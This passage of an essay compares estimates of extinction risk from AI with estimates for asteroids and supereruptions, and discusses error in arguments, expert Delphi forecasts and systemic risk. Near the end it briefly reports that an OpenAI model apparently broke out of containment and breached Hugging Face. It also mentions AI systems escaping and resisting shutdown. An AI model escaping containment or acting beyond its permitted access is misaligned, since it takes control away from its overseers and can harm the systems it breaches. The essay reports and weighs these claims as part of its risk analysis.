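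Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a danger, because wrongly dismissing a real one could kill billions of people. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI policy should resemble the emergency room or the court. Research into a possible danger does little harm if the alarm is false, so the emergency room is a good model for it. A ban on publishing AI models takes something away from identifiable people, which makes it more like a conviction. A 1% risk could therefore justify the research without justifying the ban.

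Price also considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. This reply is weak against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they reject those probabilities.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends forecasts. According to an automated summary, two of its points are that numerical forecasts let others track who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement scenarios in policy discussions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. But a record of predicting progress is only indirect evidence of how accurate someone's extinction forecast is.

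Readers can misunderstand a risk even when it is given as a number. In September 2026, Broad and Metz reported in the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that scientists consider the threat of a pandemic killing most of humanity "low, if not zero", citing Ord's figure of 1 in 30 as evidence. Ord gives that figure for engineered pandemics, which he ranks as the second most dangerous item in his table, and it is more than 300 times his total for natural risks.

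### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

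where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts a danger at one in a billion, which is the annual probability that Ord and colleagues cite for a large asteroid impact. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the result is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

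It is not pessimistic to estimate that one argument in a thousand fails. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

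The paper's main examples are particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of failing. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the physicists had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

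According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40 for a disaster involving black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. A number that small mainly reflects confidence in the theory, because the chance that physicists have misunderstood something is much greater.

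For asteroids, the correction is much smaller than in the one-in-a-billion example, because craters provide a second line of evidence. Astronomers have concluded that no asteroid of 10 km or more will hit the Earth this century. If they are right, the probability is zero. If they have missed one, the long-run average of 1 in 1.5 million a century still applies. With a 1% chance that they are wrong, the risk is

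(0 × 0.99) + (1/1,500,000 × 0.01) = 1 in 150 million

which is a hundredth of the average, the same as the upper limit Ord used in his book. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason: if one fails, the others still limit the risk.

Such an error has occurred in estimates of how often supereruptions happen. When researchers allowed for eruptions missing from the record, their estimated rate was 2.6 times the high end of the 2004 range and 42 times the low end.

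For AI, the correction can lower the estimate. Ord and colleagues note that when a probability is already fairly high, a small chance of error hardly matters, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But few people would say that the case for a 10% risk from AI has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Suppose the chance is 50%, and the risk would be 0.1% if the case failed:

(0.1 × 0.5) + (0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 5%

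Allowing for error therefore tends to raise the tiny figures for natural hazards and lower the large ones for AI, but it does not easily reverse their order. Even if the 10% estimate for AI had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sound, that alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Ord's figure for asteroids and comets.

Ord could reply that his 10% is an overall judgement that already includes his doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that any estimate that includes such doubts must be partly a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. This is also true of asteroid estimates, although the guess can change them much less.

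### How the threshold drives the result

Comparing two probabilities estimated in good faith can still mislead if they refer to different disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study, which used three rounds of the Delphi method. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

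The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" was the highest, at 21.5%. With cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses (about $12 per person worldwide). Less tangible civilisation-scale harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, also counted. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because AI already causes more damage than that each year. They admit that the different harms at each level may not be equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

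The next table compares the highest figure with estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments for the same year.

| Outcome by 2030 | Who judged it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Delphi experts, for dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
| Over 800 million deaths from AI | Earlier tournaments, as Saeri and colleagues report them | 0.01–0.35% |
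| Human extinction from AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% |

The estimates also differ in who made them and when, so the threshold does not explain the whole gap. The Delphi experts may have been unusually worried, since some nominated themselves and each rated only the risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Still, the fall from 21.5% to 0.0001% is too large to ignore when someone quotes one of these figures without its definition.

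News coverage soon simplified the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% likelihood that AI would, within five years, acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". An expert who expected only a large financial loss would also have contributed to that figure.

Natural hazards are also more likely to meet this lower threshold. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* includes a magnitude 7 eruption among dangers that could cost several trillion dollars, and puts the return period of each at no more than a few hundred years. One eruption every 300 years would mean a 1.7% chance in five years. Rougier and colleagues estimated a return period of 1,200 years for eruptions of this size, which would make it 0.42%. The chance of a supereruption with a return period of 15,000 years is 0.033%.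 The Delphi's top AI figure, 21.5%, is about 650 times the chance of a supereruption, but roughly 13 to 50 times the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption, which fits the study's threshold.

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. They also write that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. That conclusion relies on the 10% line more than their caveats justify.

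### Overlapping dangers

Separate entries can also hide connections. If the 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some entries also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%.

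The same problem arises when a list has separate entries for AI, war and pandemics. *Global systemic risk*, a web page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains that researchers typically study these dangers separately although they can interact. A local shock can spread through connected systems, and slow stresses can weaken a society before a shock arrives. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* offers a framework for studying how such features of the global system contribute to catastrophe.

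Jehn, Engler and colleagues report in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* that critics find lists such as Ord's too simple. Some would divide each risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. For a supereruption, the hazard is the ash and sulphur, exposure depends on which farmland they reach, vulnerability includes a lack of food reserves, and the response might be rationing or a ban on food exports. AI could change several of these factors without affecting the volcano. If countries relied on automated systems to distribute food and they failed in the crisis, the share of eruptions that ended in collapse might rise from 1.5% to 3%. A conventional list would include the extra risk under volcanoes, although a decision about AI caused it.

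AI could also reduce other risks. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* summarises a study that describes AI as probably more dangerous than solar storms, supervolcanoes or pandemics, but adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. By Ord's figures, nearly all of this benefit would have to come from reducing human-made dangers, because eliminating every natural risk would offset only a thousandth of the risk he assigns to AI.

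The systemic approach describes the world more realistically than a list of separate dangers, but so far it explains the connections between dangers better than it measures them. Governments also need separate entries because the agency that tracks asteroids cannot also regulate AI companies. A reasonable compromise is to keep the entries, state which deaths count under each, and avoid adding the entries together.

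### Lists without asteroids or volcanoes

Some prominent lists leave out asteroid impact and supervolcanic eruption, so the comparison does not arise. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt", because it expresses concern without a falsely precise number.

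The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947, represents the danger to humanity as minutes or seconds before midnight. At first it reflected the threat from nuclear weapons, and it now also reflects climate change, biological threats and new technologies, including AI. The time does not correspond to a probability.

Both choices make sense for a campaign to change what people do, because people cannot prevent an eruption and a constant eruption rate would never move the hands of a clock. But leaving out natural hazards rests on the assumption that they are either too unlikely to matter or beyond human influence. The low probability of a large impact supports leaving out asteroids, though people can now search for them and perhaps deflect some. The case for leaving out supereruptions is weaker, because governments could store food or plan how to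 share it. If Mani and colleagues are right that the risk from supereruptions has grown with the complexity of societies, it is also partly human-made.

Researchers have a similar bias in what they study. Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk into ten clusters. AI, climate change and pandemics each have a cluster, but asteroids and volcanoes have none of their own, although work on food security covers some of their effects. The number of papers on a danger reflects researchers' interests more than its probability.

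### What recent evidence on AI can add

Since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, more evidence has emerged about how control of AI systems can fail. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Such an incident shows that a system can escape a test environment in practice, but not that a future system could resist every attempt to stop it. Broad and Metz note that companies can still shut off systems that misbehave. They quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thinks an AI system that escapes and kills millions is "very far away" and worries much more about a virus.

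Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller and more common disasters. Volcanologists can do this with the curve that Rougier and colleagues fitted to eruptions of all sizes. Nobody has shown that AI incidents, from a computer break-in to a permanent loss of human control, follow a similar curve. AI systems also change so quickly that incidents in 2026 may be poor evidence about those in 2040.

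New evidence can raise everyone's estimate without bringing people into agreement. Suppose a set of incidents is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction from AI as in one that is not. Someone who began with the superforecasters' 0.38% should move to about 1.1%, and someone who began with the AI experts' 3% should move to about 8.5%. The higher figure is still more than seven times the lower. People may also disagree about whether the incidents are three times as likely in the first world or equally likely in both. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret every event in light of a story they have told for more than a decade.

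The Delphi forecasts will be easier to check because their five-year period ends in September 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that will be evidence against the experts' estimates, but its strength depends on how correlated the risks were. With 18 independent risks of 10%, the chance of avoiding them all was only 15%. If the risks overlapped almost completely, the chance was close to 80%, and five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the estimates. It would be even weaker evidence about the rest of the century, since the superforecasters expected almost all the danger of extinction from AI to come after 2030.
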